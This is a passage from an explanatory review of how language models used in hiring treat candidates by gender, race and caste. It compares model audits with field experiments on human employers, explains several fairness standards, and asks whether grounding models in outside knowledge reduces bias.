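# Gender and racial bias when language models assess candidates and recommend jobs, and whether grounding them in outside knowledge reduces it

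## How are language models used in hiring, and what counts as bias?

A large language model ("model" from here on) is a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Employers use models to read, score and rank job applications. Job seekers use them to find out which jobs might suit them and what pay to ask for. In both uses the output may differ by gender or race, and many researchers now study whether it does, by how much and why. Much of the disagreement in their research arises because they study different tasks under the heading of "hiring" and use "bias" to mean different things.

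Candidate assessment starts from a job and scores, ranks, shortlists or rejects people for it, while job recommendation starts from a person and suggests jobs, occupations or terms of employment. *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain* (2023), a review of the technical and legal literature, treats the two tasks as mirror images, with input and output swapped. Harm is harder for the person affected to notice in job recommendation. A rejected applicant at least knows that she applied and heard nothing. A woman who is shown jobs in office administration but none in engineering receives no rejection, and she can't compare her list with the one a similar man would have got.

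### One application from upload to interview

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) traces how recruitment software grew from keyword search into a chain of separate stages. Vendors now add language models to extract requirements from job advertisements, re-rank shortlists or explain scores, but working systems still use word matching, hard filters and human review.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a post as payroll administrator. Software first parses each résumé, turning a PDF into fields for name, employers, dates, degrees and skills. Errors at this stage affect later ones; for example, a badly parsed career break can look like missing experience. A retrieval system then compares every application with the advertisement and keeps, say, the 200 closest matches. For each of these, a language model receives the advertisement, the résumé and perhaps a scoring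 guide, and returns a number or a verdict with reasons. The system then ranks the 200, either by sorting the scores or by asking the model to compare several people side by side. Side-by-side comparison introduces position bias, a model's tendency to prefer an option because of where it appears in the prompt. Finally, a recruiter opens the top 20 and decides whom to call.

The recruiter can reorder those 20, but she can't correct the retrieval step because she never sees the 800 people it removed. Small disparities also multiply across stages. If women pass each of three stages at 90% of the men's rate, they pass all three at about 73% of the men's rate (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), though someone who checked only one stage would find a modest difference.

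Many of these systems learn from which applicants recruiters clicked on, answered or hired. Zhao and Wei object that such records mix up exposure, preference and qualification. An applicant nobody saw gets no clicks, so a system trained on clicks will rate her as a weak candidate. The best-known example of bias from such records is Amazon's experimental hiring algorithm. *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain* reports that it favoured male applicants because the company had hired more men in the past.

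Good figures on how many employers use such tools are scarce, because official surveys mostly ask about AI in general. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. The three most common uses were in sales and marketing, strategy, and IT. A 2025 survey by the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany asked specifically about human resources. *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* reports that 18% of the establishments surveyed regularly used AI in human resources and another 7% were piloting it.

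Professional associations report more AI use. AHRI (2025), the Australian association for human resources, found that 49% of employers used no AI in any part of recruitment or selection, and that screening and shortlisting were among the most popular uses for the rest. Its American counterpart, SHRM, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025. It found that 27% reported AI in recruiting, and that 60% of those in extra-large organisations reported AI somewhere in HR. SHRM sells courses and credentials in AI for HR, so its enthusiasm deserves some discount. But it also reported that 56% of respondents did not formally measure whether their AI investments had succeeded, and employers that do not measure success are unlikely to be measuring disparities.

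Public employment services use AI to match jobseekers with vacancies and profile their needs, among other tasks, according to Salvi Del Pero's (2026) slides for the OECD. None of these figures separates language models from other software. The safest reading is that a minority of employers in the United States and Germany hire with AI, probably including many of the largest, which handle the most applications.

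### The human record

Human recruiters also treat people differently by name, so a model's bias should be compared with theirs. The standard way to measure this is the paired audit, which submits applications that are identical except for a signal of identity, usually the name. In the field version, researchers seldom send one employer the same résumé twice, since the employer might notice. Instead, they assign names to résumés at random, so that over thousands of applications the groups differ only in the names.

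For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They chose the names most distinctive of Black or white babies from Massachusetts birth certificates of 1974 to 1979. They then asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped names that people did not readily associate with either race. Most advertisements received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and one résumé in each pair had a Black-sounding name.

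In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The callback gap, meaning the difference between two groups' rates of being advanced, was 3.2 percentage points. In relative terms, white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks, an advantage equal to about eight more years of experience on the résumé. Within single advertisements, about 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, almost always by calling nobody, while 8.4% favoured the white-sounding names and 3.5% the Black-sounding ones. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that a callback is not a job offer, that some employers may not infer race from a name, and that people with distinctive names do not represent everyone in their group.

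Kline, Rose and Walters asked in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022) whether all employers discriminate a little or a few discriminate a lot. They sent 83,643 applications to 108 companies drawn from the Fortune 500 and its subsidiaries. For each company, they aimed to cover 125 entry-level vacancies, each in a different county, and to send four pairs of applications to each vacancy. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively white names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for other details of the applications.

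The racial gap varied widely across companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, almost as large as the average gap. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected no more than 5% of those identifications to be wrong.

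On average, men and women fared alike. But the gender gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, wider than the spread for race, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An auditor who looked only at the average would have found no gender bias. Averaging a language model's behaviour over many occupations can hide bias in the same way.

Researchers have since applied this design to language models, with results that vary in size and even in direction. Experiments on models are cheaper and better controlled, because a model can assess the same résumé under a hundred names, while an employer who received that many copies might become suspicious. But the results are less comparable with those from studies of people than they seem. A 2-percentage-point gap in callback rates is different from a 2-point gap on a model's 100-point scale, which matters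 only if it changes who gets an interview.

### Three meanings of fair

A paired audit tests for equal treatment, meaning that two candidates who differ only in gender or race should get the same result. Researchers call a version of this standard individual fairness. Demographic parity instead requires equal selection rates, so that the same share of each group advances regardless of qualifications. A third standard requires equal accuracy across groups. Under its most common form, equal opportunity, a qualified woman must have the same chance of advancing as a qualified man. A stricter form also requires that the system wrongly advance unqualified people at the same rate in each group.

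US law covers both of the first two ideas. Kline and colleagues distinguish disparate treatment, where an employer acts on a protected characteristic itself, from practices that target something else but still have disparate effects. As an example of such a practice, they cite a 2019 federal suit against a trucking company whose physical abilities test allegedly screened out women. A test can have that effect even if nobody considers an applicant's sex. How far such rules apply to suppliers of screening software is still unresolved, and is at issue in the lawsuit against Workday.

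The usual measure of disparity in selection rates is the selection-rate ratio, which is the rate at which one group's candidates advance divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, since a smaller disparity can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may be due to chance when the numbers are small.

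A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. In an invented example, the applicants for the payroll job include 100 men and 100 women. Of these, 60 men and 40 women are qualified, perhaps because local colleges have long steered men towards accountancy. The model never uses gender. It advances 90% of the qualified applicants and, by mistake, 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Men | Women |
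|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified and advanced | 54 | 36 |
| Unqualified and advanced | 4 | 6 |
| All advanced | 58 | 42 |

The model meets the standard of equal treatment because changing an applicant's name doesn't change the result. It is also equally accurate for men and women. In both groups, qualified applicants have a 90% chance of a callback and unqualified applicants a 10% chance, so the model judges 90 of every 100 correctly. But the callback gap is 58 − 42 = 16 percentage points, and the selection-rate ratio is 42/58, or 0.72, which fails the four-fifths rule because it is below 0.8.

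A more accurate model would widen this gap if it were equally accurate for both groups. If a share *q* of a group is qualified, and the model advances qualified people with probability *t* and unqualified people with probability *f*, the group's selection rate is *tq* + *f*(1 − *q*). When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the gap between their selection rates is (*t* − *f*) times the difference in *q*, here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The gap disappears only if the same share of each group is qualified or if the model advances qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

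The employer could make the rates match, raising their ratio to 1, by advancing 50 people from each group. Even if it judged every candidate's qualifications correctly, it would then advance all 40 qualified women and 10 unqualified ones, while turning away 10 of the 60 qualified men. A qualified woman would be certain to advance and a qualified man would have an 83% chance, so a man could improve his chances by applying under a woman's name.

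The choice between these standards depends partly on values and partly on fact, and the disputed fact is usually who is qualified. In the invented case, the number of qualified candidates is given. Real systems have only a stand-in for it, such as a manager's rating or a past hiring decision. If managers rated women unfairly low, a model can predict those ratings equally accurately for both groups and still reproduce the managers' prejudice. Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity, can be checked without knowing who is qualified, but they ignore whether the right people advance. *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain* notes this weakness and reports that demographic parity is the most common definition in the field.

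The field experiments show the opposite failure, in which the rule of thumb misses a difference that a paired audit detects. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates give a ratio of 6.45/9.65, or 0.67, well under the threshold. Those of Kline and colleagues give 23.0/25.1, or 0.92, which passes even though names clearly changed employers' decisions. (The rule applies to one employer's selection procedure, so these pooled figures are only an illustration.) The gaps are fairly similar, at 3.2 and 2.1 points, and the ratios differ largely because employers in the later study contacted applicants far more often.

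Job recommendation needs its own versions of these fairness criteria because nobody passes or fails. Equal treatment means that changing a person's name does not change the recommendations. A model is steering if it recommends different occupations or job terms to people who differ only in a signal of identity. Demographic parity applies to some property of the recommended jobs. In the review's example, their average salary should have the same distribution for men, women and non-binary people. A system could meet that standard by sending everyone the same random vacancies, so meeting it is little evidence on its own that the recommendations are good.

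### Embeddings, post-training, retrieval and taxonomies

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Software usually measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and around 0 when they are unrelated. This lets a retrieval step match "ran the monthly wages" to an advertisement for payroll work even though the phrases share no words. But because the numbers come from patterns in text, they also reflect associations such as "nurse" appearing near "she". An embedding of a whole résumé is computed from everything on the page, including the name and any proxy, meaning a detail such as a hobby or a language that reveals or correlates with group membership without stating it.

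Developers first train a base model to predict the next word across a very large amount of general text. The base model can continue a document plausibly but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on judgements of which of two answers is better, until it follows instructions and conforms to norms they have chosen, which commonly include fairness towards protected groups. Post-training adjusts the associations the base model learned rather than erasing them, and the adjustment can be too small or too large.

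Knowledge grounding means making a model rely on supplied outside information as well as what it learned in training. The most common method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An engineer splits a collection of documents into passages and computes an embedding for each. A component called the retriever then embeds each question, finds the passages with the nearest embeddings and adds them to the prompt, so the model can draw on them when it answers. This process does not change the model itself. In hiring, the collection might hold job descriptions, the employer's criteria, pay surveys or notes on earlier candidates.

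An occupational taxonomy is a curated list of occupations linked to the skills they require. The European taxonomy is ESCO, maintained by the European Commission, and the American equivalent is O*NET, a US Department of Labor project. Each entry gives an occupation a standard title and description and lists its skills or tasks, so software can translate differently worded résumés and job advertisements into the same vocabulary before comparing them. Recommenders that reason over such structures are older than language models. A taxonomy can supply the documents for RAG, or separate software can use it to match candidates to jobs outside the language model.

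### Why grounding might help, and why it might not

One argument for grounding models in outside knowledge is that they use stereotypes to fill gaps in what they know about a candidate. A model asked to suggest a career for someone based on only a first name and one line of work history fills in the rest with associations from its training text. Economists describe something similar in human employers as statistical discrimination, which means judging an individual by beliefs about the average of a group. On this view, adding job-relevant facts to the prompt should make the model rely less on the name. For example, a taxonomy entry lists what payroll work requires, none of which concerns gender, and a wage table gives everyone the same figure for the occupation.

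If discrimination came mainly from missing information, it should shrink when applicants supply more reassuring facts about themselves, but an experiment with human employers found that it didn't. Bertrand and Mullainathan strengthened some résumés by adding experience, honours, certificates and language skills. Callbacks rose from 8.50% to 10.79% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black-sounding names, and the second increase could easily be due to chance. The racial gap was therefore 2.3 points among the weaker résumés and 4.1 among the stronger ones. Language models may well use extra facts more evenly than employers did, but it isn't safe to assume so.

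Some retrieved facts can also introduce bias. Labour statistics record who holds which job and what they earn in a market where women and Black workers have had worse chances. If a retrieved table breaks occupations down by sex, a model advising a woman may steer her away from a job because most people in it are men. Notes on past candidates are riskier because they include earlier hiring decisions, which may have been biased. The retriever selects documents by their similarity to a query. If that query includes the applicant's own text, two people with the same skills but different names or hobbies can end up with different documents in the prompt, so the disparity arises before the model generates its answer.

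Grounding adds outside knowledge to the prompt but does not remove the candidate's name or the proxies for gender and race. Removing them is a separate intervention with its own difficulties.

Whether grounding reduces bias also depends on the fairness standard. A precise description of what payroll work requires could help a model recognise qualified applicants of either sex, and even keep their names from affecting its decisions. But it would not change the fact that colleges sent more men into accountancy, so a fully grounded model that made no errors would advance 60 of the men and 40 of the women. That is a ratio of 0.67, lower than the error-prone model's 0.72.

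## Whom do models favour when only the name changes?

The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which a model judges each candidate alone and researchers assign names independently of qualifications. Three large audits of this kind all found that most models rate women slightly above men. Their results conflict for Black men and for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023 that favoured white and male names in one audit and women in the other two.

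### Fourteen models and a yes-or-no question

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the field experiment of Kline and colleagues with language models in place of employers. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs, sampled to match the mix of large companies in the original. For each job they made four pairs of fictitious candidates, giving 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same schooling, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or distinctively white.

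Gao and colleagues showed each model one candidate at a time and prompted it to act as an HR manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether this person should get a phone screen. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero, so that the same prompt should produce the same answer every time. They tested 14 models from eight developers on the whole set.

Most pairs carry no information about bias, because the model says yes to both candidates or no to both. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used, therefore counts only the pairs with split decisions. If names have no systematic effect, the splits should fall either way about equally often, like coin tosses. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the white name got a yes, and *c* the number in which only the Black name did. For GPT-3.5-turbo, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443. The callback gap is the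 difference divided by all pairs:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

The test statistic is (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 509² / 1,396, or about 186. Chance alone would push it above 3.84 only one time in twenty, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The four pairs for each job are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues resampled whole jobs, which gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for the gap.

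The table gives the results for every model. Positive numbers mean the model favoured white or male names, and negative numbers mean it favoured Black or female names. Release dates are from the paper, except for Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out in October 2025, a year later than the paper states.

| Model | Released | Race gap (points) | Split pairs: white only / Black only | Gender gap (points) |
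|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 953 / 443 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | −0.35 | 1,099 / 1,183 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | −0.61 | 381 / 527 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | −3.01 | 1,460 / 2,183 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | −0.16 | 428 / 467 | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | −0.37 | 926 / 1,016 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | −0.16 | 1,382 / 1,421 | −0.68 |
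| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | −1.04 | 985 / 1,234 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | −0.70 | 404 / 571 | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | −0.40 | 786 / 881 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | −1.04 | 543 / 792 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | −0.14 | 871 / 904 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | −0.67 | 193 / 354 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | −1.60 | 511 / 895 | −0.67 |

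All 13 models released after 2023 favour Black names. Seven of those gaps are significant after correcting for testing 14 models, two (Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast) are significant only without the correction, and four are not significant even without it. For gender, Gao and colleagues compared 48,048 pairs per model. Ten of the 12 later models favoured women, though Gemma's preference is not significant after the correction. Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini treated men and women alike.

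GPT-3.5-turbo's gap between white and Black names is almost exactly the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among human employers, but those employers contacted only about a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91%. When so many are approved, the harm comes from the few rejections, and the model rejected roughly 10% of Black names and 8% of white ones.

All but one of the gaps in the table are minor by the four-fifths rule, with selection-rate ratios of at least 0.8. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which advanced only about 25% of candidates and favoured women by 5.80 percentage points. It therefore advanced roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79.

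Names can affect individual decisions even when the gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b split 2,803 of its race pairs (nearly 12%), but the splits went about equally in both directions and cancelled out. Gemma-4-31B split only 547 pairs but still shows a significant gap, because its splits leaned one way. An applicant would therefore be more likely to lose out because of her particular name with GPT-oss-120b than with Gemma-4-31B, even though GPT-oss-120b favours neither group on average. Some of its splits may be noise, since a temperature of zero does not remove all randomness. Oddly, GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of candidates in the race comparison but 45% in the gender comparison, and Gao and colleagues do not explain why.

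### How much the reversal rests on

Gao and colleagues describe their main result as a reversal in the direction of bias between model generations. The evidence for the later generation is quite good, since 13 models from eight developers all show racial bias in the same direction. But the evidence for the earlier generation comes only from GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model in the panel from 2023.

Release date also doesn't fully explain the differences between models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B came out four months apart, and their race gaps differ by 2.85 points. The gaps for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, released more than a year apart, differ by 2.73 points. Size, or some choice specific to one model, can apparently matter as much as a generation.

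Gao and colleagues also report that the race and gender gaps are correlated across models, which would fit a common cause in post-training. In their published figures, the correlation is about 0.3 for the 13 models tested on both, but this too depends on GPT-3.5-turbo and drops to roughly zero without it. Claude 3 Haiku favours women by far the most but shows almost no lean on race, while Llama-3.1-8B favours Black names the most and has a modest lean on gender.

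The design also limits the findings. The jobs were all entry-level, and many of the models were the small, cheap versions that developers sell for bulk work. An employer with 10,000 applications may well buy one of these, but the results provide little evidence about the strongest models. Gao and colleagues also switched off reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, so those models answered without first working through the case.

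The prompt also gave the models only the employer, job title, location and advertisement date, with none of the advertisement's text. A real screening prompt would normally include the requirements, and an advertisement's wording can shift scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that six freely downloadable models gave women lower recommendation scores when the advertisement used "agentic" language, which stresses assertiveness and independence. "Communal" language about cooperation partly undid the penalty. Those experiments stated the candidate's identity outright, so they don't show that the same would happen with names alone, but they suggest that an audit without advertisement text misses one way bias can enter.

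### 361,000 résumés and a penalty for Black men

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew work experience, education and skills at random from real-world distributions, then gave each résumé a name that signalled race and gender. The résumés were not matched pairs, so any two candidates may differ in many ways, but random assignment evens out these differences between the groups, as it does in the field experiments on employers.

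An and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score each résumé from 0 to 100. Compared with white men who had similar résumés, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. Black candidates as a whole scored only 0.07 points below white candidates, which could be chance. Testing race without gender would have shown almost no difference, because the higher scores for Black women largely offset the lower scores for Black men.

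GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average shift of a third of a point out of 100 probably means that most résumés kept their score while a few dropped a whole step. For example, if about six in every hundred Black men's résumés fell by five points, the average would fall by 0.3. A drop matters when it takes someone below the employer's cut-off. With a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of candidates reached, An and colleagues estimated that Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than similar white men, white women were 1.4 points more likely, and Black men were 1.4 points less likely.

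These results held whether jobs had many or few women, and whether they had larger or smaller shares of Black workers. They also held when An and colleagues replaced the job title with a full advertisement from the job site Indeed, with or without an equal opportunity statement. The lack of advertisement text in Gao and colleagues' prompts may therefore be less of a concern, at least for GPT-3.5.

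The results did vary with the candidate's state. The advantage for women was larger and the penalty for Black men smaller among candidates from California and New York than among those from Florida, Georgia and Texas. An and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may have responded to each state's politics, but they call the evidence only suggestive, and five states are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

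The version that An and colleagues published in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. All five models scored women higher, and the differences in the chance of passing a cut-off were about 1 to 3 percentage points. It is less clear how many of the five penalised Black men. The journal abstract refers to "many models", while the researchers' own summary, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), refers to "most models" in one passage and describes the pattern as consistent across all five in another. It seems safest to treat the penalty as common in models of that period but not universal.

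### Real applications from would-be teachers

Invented résumés tend to be simpler and more alike than real ones. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used real applications instead in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs through a public records request to a large Texas school district, and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded video interview.

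GPT-3.5 first rated the unaltered applications from 1 to 5. The selection-rate ratios depended on the cut-off for a pass. If only a 5 counted, women did better than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white ones. If a 4 was enough, white applicants came out ahead. With a cut-off of 3, the groups were about level. All these estimates were imprecise, and even precise ones could not have shown whether the differences came from bias in the model or from some groups having stronger applicants.

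Gaebler and colleagues turned each real application into eight, one for every combination of four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white) and two genders. They replaced names, titles and pronouns throughout the résumé and interview transcript, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. Because the real college might have revealed the applicant's race, they also gave each applicant a degree from one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random. They then gave the model the job requirements, résumé and transcript, and had it write a summary of the candidate and rate them.

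They also checked whether the models could infer a candidate's race and gender from the name. When asked directly, the models gave the intended answer more than 90% of the time in most cases. Gao and colleagues report no such check. Such a check matters most when an audit finds no racial gap, because the model might treat Black and white applicants alike or might not have taken the name as a sign of race.

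Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones, with smaller differences in Mistral's models. Gaebler and colleagues then varied the task with GPT-3.5 alone and found the same pattern each time. They reworded the prompt four times, left out the summary, left out the interview and added an instruction to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance. They also moved the job from the Texas district to a mostly white one in West Virginia, because the Texas district is unusually diverse and a model might have rated minority teachers higher as a better fit for it.

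Gaebler, Goel and colleagues describe the models as "slightly favoring" women and non-white candidates in the published version of *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025). According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models*, the study covered 11 models, and the differences were often just a few percentage points.

### Where the audits clash

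All three studies tested GPT-3.5, but their results differed. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men and white candidates. Gaebler and colleagues found that it favoured women and racial minorities, and An and colleagues found that it favoured women of both races and penalised Black men. These results count against the claim that models reversed direction around 2024, since two of the three studies found no male advantage in GPT-3.5 to begin with.

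Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI revised GPT-3.5 several times under the same name. Gaebler and colleagues used the January 2024 version, while Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023. The tasks also differ. In one study the model gives a one-word verdict on a short profile, in another it scores a résumé, and in the third it gives a rating after a long transcript and a written summary. None of the three studies tests another's design on the same version of the model, so it is not yet clear which difference matters.

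The studies disagree about Black men partly because they report results differently. Only An and colleagues compare Black men with white men directly. Gaebler and colleagues estimate separate effects for race and gender, and Gao and colleagues pool men and women when comparing races. If a model favoured Black women and penalised Black men, both of these methods would give a result near the average of the two effects. The penalty almost disappeared in An and colleagues' own data when averaged this way.

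If about half of Gao and colleagues' race pairs were male, Llama-3.1-8B could be penalising Black men only if it favoured Black women by more than 6 points, which seems unlikely. For the models with race gaps near zero, an equal advantage for Black women could easily cancel out a penalty of a point or two for Black men. Gao and colleagues scored Black men, Black women, white men and white women for the same jobs, so their data could settle the question for 13 models, but they have published only the pooled results.

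A lower score for one group's résumés is evidence of racial bias only if other groups' scores fall less. In *FAIRE*, a smaller benchmark, Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) took real résumés from ten fields, altered names or activities to signal a racial group, and measured how much each model's score changed. They conclude that Llama 3.3 70B was strongly biased against Asian and Black candidates, whose scores fell by 0.36 and 0.35 points. But the same table shows a fall of 0.30 for white candidates. Llama seems to have marked down nearly any altered résumé, and the difference between Black and white versions was 0.05 on scores averaging above 4. That difference was no larger in any of the other four models.

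The one clear exception was GPT-4o, which raised the scores of Asian candidates by 0.29 and those of white and Black candidates by 0.05. The table gives no margins of error, so even this figure is uncertain. In a second test, Wen and colleagues had the models rank a man and a woman, and the two Claude models put the man first more often.

### Models from 2026

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested several models newer than any in Gao and colleagues' panel, whose newest model dates from April 2026. They paired each of 12 base résumés with 40 different names and gave them to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, the last of which Gao and colleagues had also tested. When asked for a yes or no, the models shortlisted 56% of candidates, and the rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable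 from zero. On a scale from 1 to 5, Black names scored 0.05 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Reasoning was turned off where the developer allowed it. In a small rerun of two models with reasoning on, the difference in ratings was even closer to zero.

This fits with name effects fading but doesn't prove that they are, because twelve résumés is a small sample and Vohra and Ravikiran pool five models that may differ. For Qwen3.5-397B alone, Gao and colleagues found a clear preference for Black names of about one point across 24,024 pairs.

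*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) examined caste, which Indian surnames can signal. It compared surnames from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the Indian constitution protects, with other surnames on the same résumés. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-oss-120b showed no significant difference between the groups, but individual scores still differed widely. GPT-oss-120b gave a weakened IT résumé 55 under one surname and 78 under another, though both versions had scored 85 before the weakening. Roy and colleagues selected such cases after seeing the results, and some favoured the protected groups. The cases fit the split-pair results for the same model, in which the name effect was large for some individuals but cancelled out across groups.

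Models again favour Black applicants and women when researchers state race and gender outright. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) described applicants for an operations manager's job as, for example, "a young Black woman", and had 18 models rate them out of 100. All 18 gave Black applicants higher average ratings than white ones, by 1.14 points overall, and 17 rated women higher than men, by 0.37 points overall. The 18 included Claude Sonnet 5, which Vohra and Ravikiran also audited. The largest gap between any two groups was 3.66 points, between Black women with degrees and white men without them, but 2.13 of those points come from the degree, which many employers would call a qualification. The average rating was about 95, so differences of this size might not change who gets an interview.

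None of these studies includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest models on general sale in December 2026, and nobody seems to have published a hiring audit of them.

### A breach of equal treatment or a counterweight?

Apart from the penalty for Black men, most of these results tilt towards groups that human employers have disfavoured. Gao and colleagues regard that as discrimination with the sign changed. In their view, a screener that systematically favours either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. The case for this position is easiest to see from the applicant's side. A white man who loses an interview because of his name has lost it for a reason unrelated to the job, and he is not responsible for what other employers have done. US employment law protects him as well. Knowledge at Wharton likewise warns against taking the tilt for a "fairness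 fix", because it may be an overcorrection from post-training with side effects of its own. (Gaebler and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both suspect post-training, but neither group tested it, as a later comparison of 29 models does.)

The opposing argument is that if recruiters still prefer white names, a model with a slight preference the other way may bring hiring overall closer to equality than a neutral model would. An and colleagues argue more cautiously that GPT-3.5 could mitigate gender bias, though not necessarily racial bias. One can go further and argue that a résumé is partly a record of past discrimination. An applicant who has had a harder time getting jobs may be more able than her work history suggests, in which case giving equal résumés equal scores would underrate her.

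Suppose that Qwen3.5-397B screens applicants, and recruiters who discriminate as much as the average employer in Kline and colleagues' experiment then choose among those who pass. The model advances Black candidates at about 1.02 times the white rate, and the recruiters choose them at 0.92 times the white rate. Overall, Black candidates would be chosen at about 0.94 times the white rate, so the model's tilt would remove roughly a quarter of the shortfall that the recruiters alone would produce.

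A model also applies the same lean at every company, whereas a minority of companies did much of the discriminating in that field experiment. The lean is therefore too small at those companies and unnecessary at many others. The mismatch is worse for gender. Since some companies favoured men and others women, a model that favours women everywhere would offset the bias at some companies and add to it at others. If An and colleagues are right, models would also add to the discrimination against Black men instead of offsetting it.

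The counterweight argument is therefore a weak reason to leave a tilt in place, because nobody has matched the tilt to the discrimination it is supposed to offset. It is more useful as a reminder that an employer is choosing between the model and the recruiters it would replace. A model with a one-point tilt may still treat applicants more equally than those recruiters do, and an employer can find that out only by measuring both.

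## Why do studies of hiring bias reach different answers?

Studies of hiring bias conflict less than they seem to, because researchers gave the models different tasks and measured different things. Audits that show a model one candidate at a time mostly find that it rates women slightly above men. Other studies find that models choose women in 57% of head-to-head comparisons, that they favour men's names far more often than women's, or that names make no measurable difference.

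### Scoring one person or choosing between two

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, to choose the better qualified of two job candidates. Each model received a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. The test covered 70 professions with ten job descriptions each, and each model compared every pair twice, with the names swapped the second time. About 0.4% of the 30,800 choices were unusable.

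The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. All 22 favored women by a statistically significant margin, and women were chosen more often in every profession, although the difference for carpenters could be due to chance. Rozado then had the models score the same CVs one at a time, from 1 to 10. Women still scored higher on average, but only by 0.09 of a standard deviation, and the difference was not statistically significant for any single model.

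Forcing a model to choose between two candidates magnifies a small preference. Language models wrote all of Rozado's CVs from similar prompts, so two CVs for the same profession were often about equally good. A model that scores each CV separately can give both an 8, because rounding hides a slight preference for women. If the model has to choose one, the same preference can decide which it picks. Rozado argues that such close choices resemble the last stage of hiring, when an employer chooses among similar finalists. They are less like the first stage, where applicants differ much more.

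Results also depend on which jobs a study includes. The models Rozado tested chose women more often in professions where women hold a larger share of the real jobs, with a correlation of 0.48. An audit of only female-dominated professions would therefore show a larger preference for women than an audit of only the building trades.

### Who comes first in the prompt

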